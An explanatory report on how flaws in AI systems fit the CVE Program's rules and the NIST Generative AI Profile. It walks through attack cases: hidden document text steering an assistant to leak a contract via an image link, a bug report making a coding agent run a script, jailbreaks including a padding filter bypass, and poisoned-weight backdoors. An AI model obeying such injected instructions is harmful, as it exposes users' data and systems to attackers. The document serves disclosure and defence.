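# Disclosing vulnerabilities in AI systems with CVE Records and the NIST Generative AI Profile

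## What CVE, coordinated disclosure and the NIST profile are

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security weakness in a product to the people who can fix it or protect themselves from it. For most software, this follows a settled process in which a researcher privately tells the supplier (the company, project or person that makes or maintains the product), the supplier prepares a fix, and both publish on an agreed date. The publication usually carries an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. Suppliers, customers and security tools can all use this identifier to refer to the same problem.

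Security problems in AI products go through the same process, but much of what can go wrong with an AI system fits that process badly or not at all. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers a wider range of harms in a voluntary guide, NIST AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile ("the Profile").

### A document that makes an assistant leak files

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant for office work that can search a user's files and summarise documents. An attacker emails the user a report containing instructions for any AI system that reads it, hidden in white text on a white page. The instructions are to find the user's latest contract and include an image in the answer, with the contract's text in the image's web address. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant follows the hidden instructions, opens the contract and includes the image in its answer. The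 user's device then tries to load the image, which sends the contract's text to the attacker's server without the user clicking on anything.

The *model* in this story is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. The *application* is the product around it, including the chat window, file access and the code that displays images. Developers often join the two with a *framework*, a reusable library for connecting models to documents and tools. The assistant is also an *agent*, because the model chooses actions, such as opening a file, and the application carries them out. The model, framework and application may come from three different organisations, so it isn't always clear who should receive the report.

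The attack is a *prompt injection*, an input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker can type the input directly or, as here, hide it in content that the system reads. It works because the model receives the user's request and the document as one text and cannot reliably tell instructions from content. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that makes a model produce content its developer meant it to refuse, such as directions for building a weapon. The person who types a jailbreak usually wants the result, whereas the user who opens the hostile document is the victim of the attack. Hidden instructions may also include a jailbreak to get past the model's training.

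A *weakness* is a type of error. The assistant has at least two: it lets a stranger's text steer a model with access to private files, and it loads images from any server. A *vulnerability* is an exploitable instance of such weaknesses in a particular product. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), exploiting it must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, the secrecy of data, its correctness, and access to it), or the conditions must allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The leaked contract is a loss of confidentiality. The *exploit* is the working means of attack, in this case the document, which anyone who can copy text can reuse.

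A *flaw* is any reproducible fault in an AI system that can cause harm, so the term is broader than *vulnerability*. If the assistant regularly drops the word "not" when it summarises contract clauses, it has a flaw, even without an attacker or a security breach. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. A researcher who tries the hostile document on a test account has shown a vulnerability without causing an incident. If a firm signs a damaging contract because it relied on a garbled summary, that is an incident even if no vulnerability was involved.

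### Why researchers report privately first

The researcher with the test account could post the document online the same day. Advocates of immediate publication, or "full disclosure", say that attackers may already know the trick, and that customers who hear of it can at least cut off the assistant's access to their files. They also distrust suppliers, who have less reason to hurry when nobody else knows about a problem. Immediate publication puts customers who do not read the post in time at risk. The risk is high for this kind of attack, because copying a paragraph of hidden text takes far less skill than turning a description of a memory error into a working program.

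Under non-disclosure, the supplier repairs the assistant quietly and leaves the details unpublished. This protects users only until someone else finds the same vulnerability, though supporters argue that any description helps imitators. Customers running an old version have no reason to update, and other suppliers who may have made the same mistake get no warning. Non-disclosure can also suit a finder who would rather sell or use the vulnerability than see it fixed.

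Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is a compromise between these positions. The researcher tells those who can fix the problem and keeps it private for an agreed period, the *embargo*. The supplier prepares a fix during that time, and then both publish. How long the embargo should last depends on how quickly the supplier can repair the product and how soon somebody else is likely to find the same vulnerability. Cheap automated searching makes others likely to find it sooner, which weakens the case for long embargoes.

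CVD has official backing. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on setting up disclosure programs with the National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). The CVE Program does not prescribe a disclosure policy. Its rules only describe what such policies commonly contain, including reasonable attempts to notify the supplier, expected response times, an embargo and a coordinated publication date. A researcher can therefore publish a vulnerability without an embargo, and it can still receive a CVE ID.

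### How the CVE Program works

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, launched the CVE program in 1999 with federal sponsorship, according to MeriTalk. The program publishes CVE Records, structured public entries that each describe one vulnerability under one CVE ID. Organisations outside MITRE, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), do most of the work. Each CNA can assign IDs and publish records within a defined scope. Many are suppliers covering their own products; others are open-source foundations, research groups, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports. There were 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

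Scope determines which CNA has the first opportunity to assign the ID. If the company that sells the leaking assistant is a CNA for its own products, that company goes first. If it is not, a CNA for research or coordination may have a scope that fits. A CNA of last resort assigns the ID when no other CNA will or can. Each Root supervises a group of CNAs and approves their scopes, and the Top-Level Roots are above the Roots. Scope disputes that the Roots cannot settle go to the CVE Board, which also approves the program's rules and can revoke a CNA's status. The CVE Program lists MITRE as the Secretariat, a Top-Level Root and a CNA of last resort.

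### Funding and governance

MITRE operates the CVE program and CISA pays for it. CISA's $57.8 million contract with MITRE was due to expire in April 2025. CISA extended it at the last minute by 11 months, to March 2026, The Record reported. Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025) recounts that, in the confusion, members of the CVE Board announced the CVE Foundation, a new non-profit that could take over the program.

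CISA responded to such proposals by claiming leadership of the program for itself. It argued that private entities face conflicts of interest and put shareholder value ahead of national security. A non-profit has no shareholders, so this argument applies to the Foundation only if its donors would have similar interests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* argues instead that other countries should now share the cost and control of the program, which only the US government has funded so far.

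The immediate threat to the CVE program's funding has passed. Minutes of a CVE Board meeting on 21 January 2026, quoted in a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social, record an assurance of "no funding cliff in March". CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract, and the program appears to have become a protected line in CISA's budget, according to unnamed sources cited in Brumfield's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*. In April Lindsey Cerkovnik, then chief of the CISA branch that coordinates disclosures, called the funding secure but declined to give specifics. In a July analysis for the security company runZero, Tod Beardsley, a Board member and former CISA official, still described the money as year-to-year. Both accounts can be true, since a protected budget line may still need renewing every year.

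The program's legal basis is weaker than its finances. Beardsley counts 21 full Board members and three liaisons, many of them from US software vendors and none from a foreign government. CISA holds three of the 24 seats and appoints no members, though funding the program gives it more influence than its seats suggest. A proposed amendment to the annual US defence bill would put the program and its Board under CISA by statute. It would cap the Board at 15 members, let CISA's director appoint the rotating members and remove them only for cause, and keep appropriated money available until spent. Beardsley would welcome a Board with real authority over the program's operator. He also fears that overt US control might lead other countries to build their own numbering systems, though he notes that they cooperate readily enough with NASA.

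On 30 June 2026 the House of Representatives voted down the rule for debating the defence bill, so members never reached the amendment. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that the amendment was still a proposal in August, when officials warned Congress against rules that would be too rigid for the program to adapt.

The number of CVE Records has grown faster than forecast. The program published 48,171 in 2025, and in February 2026 the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) predicted 50,000 for the year. According to *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026), the count had passed 67,000 by mid-September and was expected to reach 96,000 by the end of December. Also in September, CISA published a plan for better governance, wider participation, stronger data infrastructure and more accurate records.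 Sceptical outside experts objected that the plan did not address the problem of software identifiers and that CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure improvement, as *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported.

### CVE, CWE, CVSS and NVD

A CVE ID only names a vulnerability. Three other systems describe its cause and severity, and people often confuse them with CVE because their data appear side by side.

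| System | Job | Maintainer | In the case of the leaking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Names one vulnerability | CVE Program | One ID, with a record of the product and its affected versions |
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | Classifies the cause | MITRE | The type of error that lets text in a document act as instructions |
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | Rates severity from 0 to 10 | FIRST | A score based on how the attack arrives, what the user must do and what leaks |
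| National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | Adds data to CVE Records | NIST | The record again, with a score, a cause and a standard product name |

For years most companies took their vulnerability data from the NVD. NIST's analysts read the public information on each CVE Record and added a score, a weakness type and product names that software could match against a list of installed programs. According to the CVE Foundation's *Improving CVE*, funding trouble late in 2023 left NIST unable to do this for every record. The CVE Program then began urging CNAs to supply the data themselves, and about a fifth of the active ones started adding scores and weakness types. The Foundation wants to build replacements for parts of this system, so it has an interest in describing the system as broken. Even so, a CVE Record may be published without a score or weakness type.

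### Flaws in AI systems and flaws found by AI

News about AI and vulnerabilities is often about AI finding them. In testing, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. It combined several in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, to get from ordinary user access to full control of a machine. Those vulnerabilities are in conventional software, so their records don't need to include anything about AI. The leaking assistant's flaw is in an AI system, whether another model finds it or a person does by reading the application's code.

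Reports from AI tools compete with reports about the assistant for the attention of the same CNAs and suppliers. Cerkovnik observed that some of the tools find valid vulnerabilities while others turn up "things with less value". Infosecurity Magazine also quotes her as wanting AI companies "better represented" in the CVE program. Such a company could become a CNA for vulnerabilities that its models find in other people's software, or for those in its own products. An expert at the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, named Anthropic as a potential CNA for the first reason. For a researcher holding the hostile document, the useful CNA is an AI company that covers its own products.

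### The NIST profile

The Profile, which NIST published in July 2024, applies the agency's general AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes twelve risks, including false statements made with confidence, harmful bias and weak information security, and suggests voluntary actions to address them. NIST wrote it separately from CVE. A CVE Record publicly identifies particular versions of the assistant that leak files, while the Profile helps an organisation decide how to test, deploy and monitor such an assistant. The Profile also covers the drafting error in the contract summaries, which has no obvious place in CVE. Although NIST also runs the NVD, the Profile has no role in assigning CVE IDs.

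## Which AI flaws qualify for a CVE ID

A flaw in an AI system qualifies for a CVE ID when a CNA decides that it is a vulnerability in a product. Since 25 August 2026, CNAs have made this decision under version 4.2.0 of the CNA Operational Rules. The rules mention artificial intelligence only once, in a list of technologies that a CNA may not use as the sole basis for its decision. The other rules are general, so CNAs must decide how a rule about detection techniques or default settings applies to a language model. A fault that lets a model file take over the computer loading it clearly qualifies, while a jailbreak usually doesn't, though that depends on how the CNA interprets the rules.

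### The rules on what counts as a vulnerability

In the CVE Program's rules, "MUST" and "MUST NOT" mark requirements for a CNA, "SHOULD" and "SHOULD NOT" mark recommendations, and "MAY" marks an option. Most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations, so two CNAs can both follow them and still disagree about whether a flaw qualifies.

Rule 4.1 defines a vulnerability in terms of either harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, or violation of a security policy. The first alternative requires an "instance" of a weakness in a product, so a prompt injection attack must work in an identifiable product. Evidence that language models in general are vulnerable to prompt injection isn't enough. The security policy in the second alternative can be implicit, so a supplier need not have written down that strangers' emails shouldn't control its assistant.

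Under rule 4.1.2, behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Examples of impact are more access for an attacker, reduced availability of the target, or another violation of security policy. This excludes a flaw that makes an assistant drop the word "not" from contract summaries, even if the error costs a lot of money. Rule 4.1.1 recommends that other CNAs agree with a supplier's decision that a vulnerability exists, but there is no matching recommendation for when a supplier denies one.

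Rule 4.1.3 covers insecure default settings. In the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, the previous version, the rule was a single sentence recommending that CNAs treat such settings as vulnerabilities. Version 4.2.0 adds that a default should count as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation, or if it causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. A CNA may exempt a default that is widely known and consistently well documented. Well-documented settings changes made by an authorised user should not count as vulnerabilities. For AI agents, the setting at issue is often whether the agent asks the user before it acts.

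Physical attacks (4.1.4) generally don't qualify, unless the product has a security feature that defends against them or a supported claim that the product does so. Brute-force attacks on availability (4.1.5), such as flooding an assistant with expensive requests, generally don't qualify either, although a CNA may treat the lack of a common defence as a vulnerability.

Rule 4.1.6 covers defences that inevitably miss some attacks, such as malware scanners. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. The rule does not mention AI guardrails, the filters and training that suppliers use to keep a model from obeying hostile prompts or writing harmful text. Applying the rule to guardrails is an interpretation, though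 a natural one, since no supplier has a guardrail that stops every hostile prompt.

The previous version had a different exception, since dropped, for a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". If a supplier advertised a filter against a particular kind of prompt, a prompt that got past it could have led to a CVE ID. The words "for example" still leave the list of exceptions open, and rule 4.4 includes violation of a security "policy or claim" among the matters a CNA has to judge. A product's failure to do what its supplier claims can therefore still count, but a researcher has less explicit wording to cite.

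Rule 4.1.7 forbids CNAs to treat general-purpose, deliberately malicious code, such as a virus, as a vulnerability, because the code is not a flaw in a product. Rule 4.1.8 allows them to count a product that someone has modified to become malicious, such as a trojan horse or a product with a backdoor.

Rule 4.2.3 forbids a CNA from using the type of technology as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign a CVE ID, and it names cloud services, artificial intelligence and machine learning. Art Manion and Kent Landfield presented this change at a workshop for CNAs in October 2024, summarised in the workshop notes as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" (CVE Program, 2024). CNAs keep their discretion over what to assign for, according to the same notes. A CNA may therefore reject a report because the model's behaviour has no security impact, but not just because the report concerns a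 model.

If a CNA has made a reasonable effort and still cannot decide whether an issue is a vulnerability, rule 4.4.3 recommends assigning an ID so that people can at least identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus then forms about that kind of issue, the program must consider updating its rules. Rule 4.4.3 helps researchers only when the CNA is in doubt, so a CNA that feels sure a jailbreak is not a vulnerability has no reason to apply it.

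The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a new six-month trial for AI companies whose models find large numbers of vulnerabilities, gives the opposite advice. Participants must not assign an ID if untrusted input could reach the fault only in installations that are unsupported or lack "meaningful real-world security relevance". The pilot supplements the Operational Rules without replacing them, so participants have to reconcile the two in doubtful cases.

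Once a CNA accepts that a vulnerability exists, it should assign an ID if the flaw is within its scope and is public or soon will be. Under Rule 4.2.7, it should do so whether or not a fix is available, which matters for AI because some model flaws have no complete fix.

### Results for five AI flaws

The table gives the likely result for five common kinds of AI flaw, and how far it rests on the text of the rules.

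| Flaw | Does it qualify? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch runs code hidden in a model file (CVE-2025-32434) | Yes | The definition covers it directly |
| Prompt injection makes an agent run a command | Usually | The definition covers the attacker's access; the effect of approval settings is partly interpretation |
| A jailbreak produces forbidden text | Usually not | Interpretation of rules 4.1.2 and 4.1.6 |
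| An attacker poisons a model's weights | The CNA may choose | Rule 4.1.8 gives the choice; applying it to weights is interpretation |
| An attacker extracts private training data | Arguably | Interpretation of the definition |

### A model file that runs code when loaded

PyTorch is a widely used framework for building and running models. Developers share trained models as files, often in Python's "pickle" format, which can contain instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file. An attacker can therefore hide a program in what looks like a model. PyTorch offered a restricted loading mode, `weights_only=True`, which was supposed to accept a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and reject anything that could run code. CVE-2025-32434 identifies a flaw in versions up to 2.5.1 that allowed a malicious file loaded in this mode to give an attacker control of the user's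 computer. Version 2.6.0 fixed it.

This is the easiest of the five cases. Control of the computer harms confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the restricted mode amounted to an explicit security policy, which the attack violated. The flaw is in the framework's code, so it does not matter that the file contains a model. The hostile file does not get its own ID because it is malicious code (4.1.7).

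PyTorch's old default is harder to judge. Before version 2.6, the loading function used the unrestricted mode unless the developer chose otherwise. That enabled direct exploitation, which suggests a vulnerability under rule 4.1.3. But warnings about pickle files were well known, and a CNA may exempt a default that is widely known and well documented. PyTorch then made the restricted mode the default. When a supplier changes a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree that the vulnerability existed, so a CNA would have to decide whether PyTorch made the change for that reason or as a general precaution.

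### Prompt injection that makes an agent run a command

Suppose a coding agent reads the public list of bug reports for a software project. A stranger posts a report with a hidden instruction to download a script and run it, and the agent does so on the programmer's computer. The stranger gains access they did not have before, which is the first example of a security impact in rule 4.1.2.

The attack fooled the model, which may be unavoidable, but it also got the application to run a stranger's command with the programmer's privileges. The supplier might reply that a model's resistance to hostile instructions is an inherently imperfect defence, so getting past it should not count under rule 4.1.6. That argument covers only the first part of the attack. Limits on what an agent may do without permission are access controls, which users can expect to work every time, and the supplier can repair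 them without making the model harder to fool.

Whether the flaw qualifies then depends largely on the approval setting. If the agent normally asks before it runs a command, and the hidden text gets it to skip that step, the attack breaks an explicit policy and the flaw clearly qualifies. If the product comes with approval switched off, a CNA should ask whether that is an insecure default. If the programmer switched approval off despite a clear warning, rule 4.1.3.5 recommends against treating that change as a vulnerability. This exemption could matter a great deal, because people who want an agent to work unattended for hours have good reason to switch approval off. It does not cover a separate fault in the product, such as a sandbox that fails to contain the command.

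CNAs were assigning CVE IDs for prompt injection well before the current rules. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counted four AI-related CVE IDs in 2024, all involving prompt injection, and thirteen in the part of 2025 it covered, including one involving the code editor Cursor. These counts are so low that they must rest on a narrow definition of "AI-related".

### Jailbreaks

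An ordinary jailbreak may produce dangerous text, but it does not give the user access to anyone's computer, account or data. On this reading, it has no security impact under rule 4.1.2. Many suppliers take a similar view of their own products. OpenAI, for example, excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability reporting.

The CVE Program's AI Working Group discussed a closely related question at the October 2024 workshop. According to the CVE Program, CNAs do not assign IDs for poor responses from a language model, though a model that violates an explicit or implicit security policy could warrant one. The group added that suppliers generally do not specify what their models will refuse to generate. Unless a supplier says what its model must refuse, a researcher will struggle to show that a jailbreak violated a policy.

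Some suppliers publish rules against weapons instructions, and a researcher could point to those. The supplier would answer that a content policy governs what the model writes, whereas a security policy governs who can access or change what. Both sides can cite the definition, which does not settle whether a content policy is also a security policy.

Under Rule 4.1.6, the supplier can also argue that a guardrail that blocks most harmful requests but misses a few is an inherently imperfect defence. The researcher may be able to respond using the rule's exceptions. If a prompt filter stops checking after a certain number of characters, so that any request gets through behind enough padding, it has a specific implementation error that the supplier can fix. The researcher could also argue that a guardrail that fails against almost any rewording is "fundamentally ineffective", but the rules set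 no threshold for that.

A jailbreak can become part of a vulnerability when the model controls access to something. For example, a customer-service bot might be able to read every customer's orders, with only a written instruction to keep it from sharing one customer's orders with another. If a user gets the bot to ignore that instruction and obtains a stranger's address, that is a loss of confidentiality. The weakness is the supplier's decision to rely on the model to enforce permissions, and the supplier can correct it by restricting which records the bot can read.

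### Poisoned weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by altering its weights or slipping chosen examples into its training data. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. For example, a poisoned coding model might write insecure code only when a developer's files mention a particular company.

If an attacker breaks into a developer's account and replaces a popular model with a backdoored copy, rule 4.1.8 fits well because the attacker has modified a legitimate product to make it malicious. The rule uses the word "MAY", so a CNA can assign an ID or decline. If the attacker instead trains a malicious model and uploads it under an attractive name, rule 4.1.8 doesn't fit because no legitimate product was modified. The nearest rule is then 4.1.7, which forbids an ID for general-purpose malicious code, but it is debatable whether a file of weights is "code"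 and whether a backdoor aimed at one company is "general purpose".

A developer who unknowingly trains on web pages that an attacker has poisoned falls between these cases. Nobody tampered with the finished product, but customers receive a legitimate model with a backdoor in it. Rule 4.1.8 also covers "similar supply chain compromises", which seems broad enough to include this, though the rules do not say so explicitly. In any of these cases the CNA needs reasonable evidence, such as a trigger that works every time. Suspicious entries in a training set are probably not enough without a demonstrated effect on the model.

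### Extraction of training data

Models memorise parts of their training text, and an attacker can sometimes recover them with well-chosen prompts. If a hospital trains a public chatbot on patients' letters, and a researcher gets it to repeat a name and a diagnosis, the case fits a literal reading of the definition because it involves a specific product, a repeatable attack and a loss of confidentiality. If the recovered text is a public news article, the publisher may have a copyright complaint, but the attack has exposed nothing confidential.

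A *membership inference* attack reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data. That can still be sensitive. If all the records came from one clinic, an attacker who learns that someone's record was among them also learns that the person was a patient there.

The argument against assigning an ID is that every large model memorises some of its training data, so leaking that data is a property of the technology and not a weakness in one product. No rule addresses memorisation directly. A CNA that is still unsure after considering both arguments should assign an ID under rule 4.4.3. It should not refuse merely because the supplier would have to retrain the model to fix the leak.

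### NVIDIA's case against CVE IDs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (2025) makes the most detailed case for a narrow view. It sorts the issues behind proposed model CVEs into three groups. The first is faults in the framework or application around the model. The second is supply-chain problems, such as tampered weights, which NVIDIA would track by other means. The third is statistical behaviour, including memorisation and susceptibility to hostile inputs, which NVIDIA considers inherent in models and not a vulnerability.

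NVIDIA's argument relies on a comparison with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. In the "blind" variant, the attacker extracts secret data one bit at a time while the database works as designed. Security teams blame the website that passed on the commands. NVIDIA holds that a model under attack is likewise performing its normal computation on whatever the application allows through, so any CVE ID should go to the application.

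NVIDIA proposes two questions. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is unique to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it rather than merely restate an attack that works on all models. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost every case. It traces the theft of a model's weights to services that allow unlimited queries or return overly detailed outputs. For leaked training data, it recommends query monitoring or differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. It blames jailbreaks on applications that do not detect or contain hostile prompts. When loading a model causes code to run, it blames the framework or file format.

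The one exception is deliberate poisoning. NVIDIA calls a backdoor planted in particular weights "a discrete, trackable artifact" and says it may warrant a CVE ID, but thinks checking where data and models came from would often work better.

NVIDIA's tests and the rules give similar results in three of the five cases. Under both, the PyTorch ID belongs to the framework, the agent that runs a stranger's command is a faulty application, and a planted backdoor may qualify. They also mostly agree on jailbreaks, though for different reasons. They disagree most over training data, where NVIDIA's tests are stricter.

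One reason is that NVIDIA paraphrases only part of the definition. It describes a vulnerability as a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. It omits the alternative criterion, which covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy. A product can meet that criterion without malfunctioning. For example, a product with an insecure default works as its supplier intended but should still get an ID.

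The question about uniqueness is partly justified, because the definition requires an instance in a product and an ID for "all language models" would be useless. But the type of vulnerability need not be rare. SQL injection affects thousands of websites and programs for the same reason, and each faulty product can have its own ID. If one version of a chatbot reveals patients' letters and the next does not, customers can use an ID to identify the version to avoid, even if memorisation is common. NVIDIA also writes that CVE IDs exist for "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but the rules recommend assigning one even when no fix exists.

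The comparison with SQL injection is imperfect because programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending a database its commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one text, and the application around it has no equally dependable way to separate them. The application's developer can limit the damage but cannot remove the cause. Differential privacy raises a similar difficulty because NVIDIA describes it as a measure for the surrounding system, but developers usually apply it during training, which changes the model itself.

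NVIDIA's advice does not breach rule 4.2.3, because the company gives reasons based on impact and allows an exception. A CNA that shortened the advice to "no CVE IDs for models" would break the rule by deciding on technology alone.

### The case for tracking flaws in models

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that the existing CVE infrastructure should be extended to cover poisoning and similar attacks on AI. The company, which sells protection for AI systems, points out that these attacks corrupt how a model reasons and may stay hidden for a long time, while conventional security tools are built for software that behaves predictably. It argues that organisations would adopt an extension faster than a new system because they already use CVE. It also cites the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged sharing known AI vulnerabilities through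 existing cyber channels.

CVE rule 4.1.8 lets a CNA treat a maliciously modified product as a vulnerability but does not require it to, so whether a backdoored model gets an ID might depend on which CNA receives the report. Palo Alto Networks therefore goes too far when it writes that CVE excludes backdoored models and poisoned datasets because the program covers vulnerabilities and not malicious components. The version of the rules in force when the company wrote had the same provision. Poisoned datasets are a harder case, because an ID requires an affected product and it is unclear whether a collection of training examples is one. The company's complaint is strongest for models that were malicious from the start, which rule 4.1.7 may exclude altogether.

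The security company Zafran makes a more practical argument in *No CVE, No Problem*, which is that AI-specific problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack CVE-like identifiers. This is plausible when customers have to act, such as by replacing a model file. The argument is weaker for a jailbreak that a supplier can block on its own servers and that someone can soon reword to get around the block.

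CISA, too, once urged AI engineers to track vulnerabilities in models with something like CVE. The consultancy StackAware objected in *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* that CVE already produces too much noise and that AI systems are non-deterministic, so the same input can give different outputs. The noise objection has grown stronger as the number of records has risen. Non-determinism is a weaker reason to refuse an ID, because some conventional vulnerabilities depend on split-second timing and can also be exploited only some of the time. The rules call for reasonable evidence, which a researcher can supply by reporting how often an attack succeeds.

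*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined about 128,000 CVE Records from 2021 to 2025 to see whether the program was ready for AI. It used a system of AI agents, some of which criticised the others' answers, to classify records as attacks on AI itself, faults in the AI supply chain, or unrelated to AI. Roughly 2,000 records (about 1.57%) were relevant to AI, and about two-thirds of those concerned traditional vulnerabilities. This agrees with NVIDIA's claim that most of the problems are in the surrounding software. However, it is weak evidence about which flaws should qualify, because the records exclude any reports about models that CNAs may have rejected.

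### The AI Working Group's unpublished guidance

The CVE Program has been trying to settle these questions since 2024. Its AI Working Group grew out of informal meetings, and the Board had to point out that the group had no charter yet and that no vote had been held to create it. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 21 August list four topics. Faults in AI tools seemed straightforward, but the group was less sure about poor output, a model trained for medicine and then applied to business, and services that change daily and so have no stable version to cite in a record. Under the rules, the medical example fairly clearly doesn't qualify, since bad business advice has no security impact. The group also discussed whether a model that writes vulnerable code should get an ID, and noted that the same model can write both secure and insecure code.

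By December the group had 30 members and had designed a survey to find out what in AI is "CVE-able". According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 11 December, one Board member considered the matter urgent because outside organisations might otherwise set the scope of CVE for AI. The survey asked members in which specific cases they would assign an ID. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". People who had spent months on the subject could not agree, so ordinary CNAs are likely to disagree too. The group responded by working on common terms, including the difference between a model and a system, and on "guardrails" for assignment, meaning limits on what CNAs should accept.

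This work became a "playbook" for deciding which AI flaws should get IDs. The CVE Program (2025) planned to review the first draft on 12 May, together with a proposal to tag AI-related records, but missed that date. By the middle of the year, the group expected the first draft on 7 July and had collected a sample of existing AI-related records to compare, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025).

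On 1 October 2025, the Board discussed a draft playbook for organisations that release products with AI in them. The draft concentrated on prompt injection and on faults in loading model files, the two cases where the rules are clearest. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that day record the group's view that most issues arise in applications, not in models. This is close to NVIDIA's position, but the two views are not independent, because Erick Galinkin, one of the two people listed as presenting the group's work in October 2024, appears in later program notes as a speaker from NVIDIA. Board members wanted the playbook to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits. They had not decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post, but they supported putting worked examples on the CVE website.

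The program does not appear to have published a final version of the playbook. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), from an event three weeks after that Board meeting, describe no session on it. In July 2026 the program held a public forum on AI and vulnerabilities, with more than 700 people registered, but it was about vulnerabilities that AI finds. The organisers presented it as a chance to listen, not to announce policy, and the notes (CVE Program, 2026) contain no guidance on which AI flaws qualify. Participants did say that deciding whether a report qualifies for CVE was part of their growing workload. A month later the Board approved version 4.2.0 of the rules, which includes nothing on AI in its list of other useful documents and no AI-specific changes in its revision history.

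CNAs therefore still settle unclear cases one at a time. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a dispute in which one CNA initially did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability. A second CNA disagreed and eventually published the CVE Record.

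## How to write the CVE Record, field by field

After a CNA decides that a flaw is a vulnerability, it writes a CVE Record. People read the record to learn what is wrong and what to do about it. Security tools compare it with a list of installed software and raise an alert when a product matches. To serve both, CNAs write records in JSON, a text format that stores values in named fields.

The CVE Record schema defines the available fields and what each may contain. The CVE Program's Quality Working Group maintains the schema, and the CVE Board has the final say on changes, according to the program's *CVE Record Format*. Records published in October 2026 use version 5.2, which the program released a year earlier.

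### Metadata and containers

A record has a block of metadata and one or more containers, each holding information from one organisation. The metadata (`cveMetadata`) consists of the CVE ID, the CNA that assigned it, the record's state and several dates. The program's submission system, CVE Services, controls these values. The state is either PUBLISHED or REJECTED. Rejected records stay on the public list so that anyone who finds the ID can see that it is no longer valid.

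The CNA's container (`cna`) has everything the rules require. Each record has exactly one, because only one CNA can assign the ID. Other approved organisations, called Authorized Data Publishers, can add their own containers (`adp`). According to the CVE Program, CISA uses its container for ratings under Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision method that gives no score, and to record whether the vulnerability is in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. For some records, CISA also adds scores, weakness types or product names that the CNA left out. The CVE Program has a container for references it has added since July 2024, so a tool that reads only the CNA's container can miss those references.

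### GitLab's CVE-2026-96893

GitLab's platform for storing and building software includes AI agents. In October 2026, GitLab published a CVE Record for a flaw in how the platform assembles the text it gives those agents. The table summarises the whole record as it appears in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page of a European database that republishes CVE Records.

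| Field | Content of CVE-2026-96893 |
|---|---|
| `cveMetadata` | Assigned by GitLab; state PUBLISHED; reserved 23 September, published 13 October, updated 14 October 2026 |
| `title` | The name of the weakness type, followed by "in GitLab" |
| `affected` | GitLab from 19.1 up to but not including 19.2.8, from 19.3 to before 19.3.5, and from 19.4 to before 19.4.2; all other versions unaffected |
| `descriptions` | Under certain conditions, a logged-in user could insert crafted content into an agent's instructions, which might cause commands to run under other users' names |
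| `problemTypes` | CWE-1427, the weakness type for badly constructed prompts |
| `metrics` | CVSS 3.1 score of 7.3 (high) |
| `references` | An item in GitLab's issue tracker and the release notes for 19.4.2 |
| `credits` | A GitLab employee, as finder |
| `solutions` | Upgrade to 19.2.8, 19.3.5, 19.4.2 or later |
| CISA's container (`adp`) | No known exploitation; not automatable; total technical impact |

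An administrator can act on this record quickly by comparing the installed version with the three ranges. The record is less helpful to an administrator who can't upgrade right away. GitLab doesn't explain what the "certain conditions" are or which agent feature has the flaw, so they can't tell whether switching something off would help.

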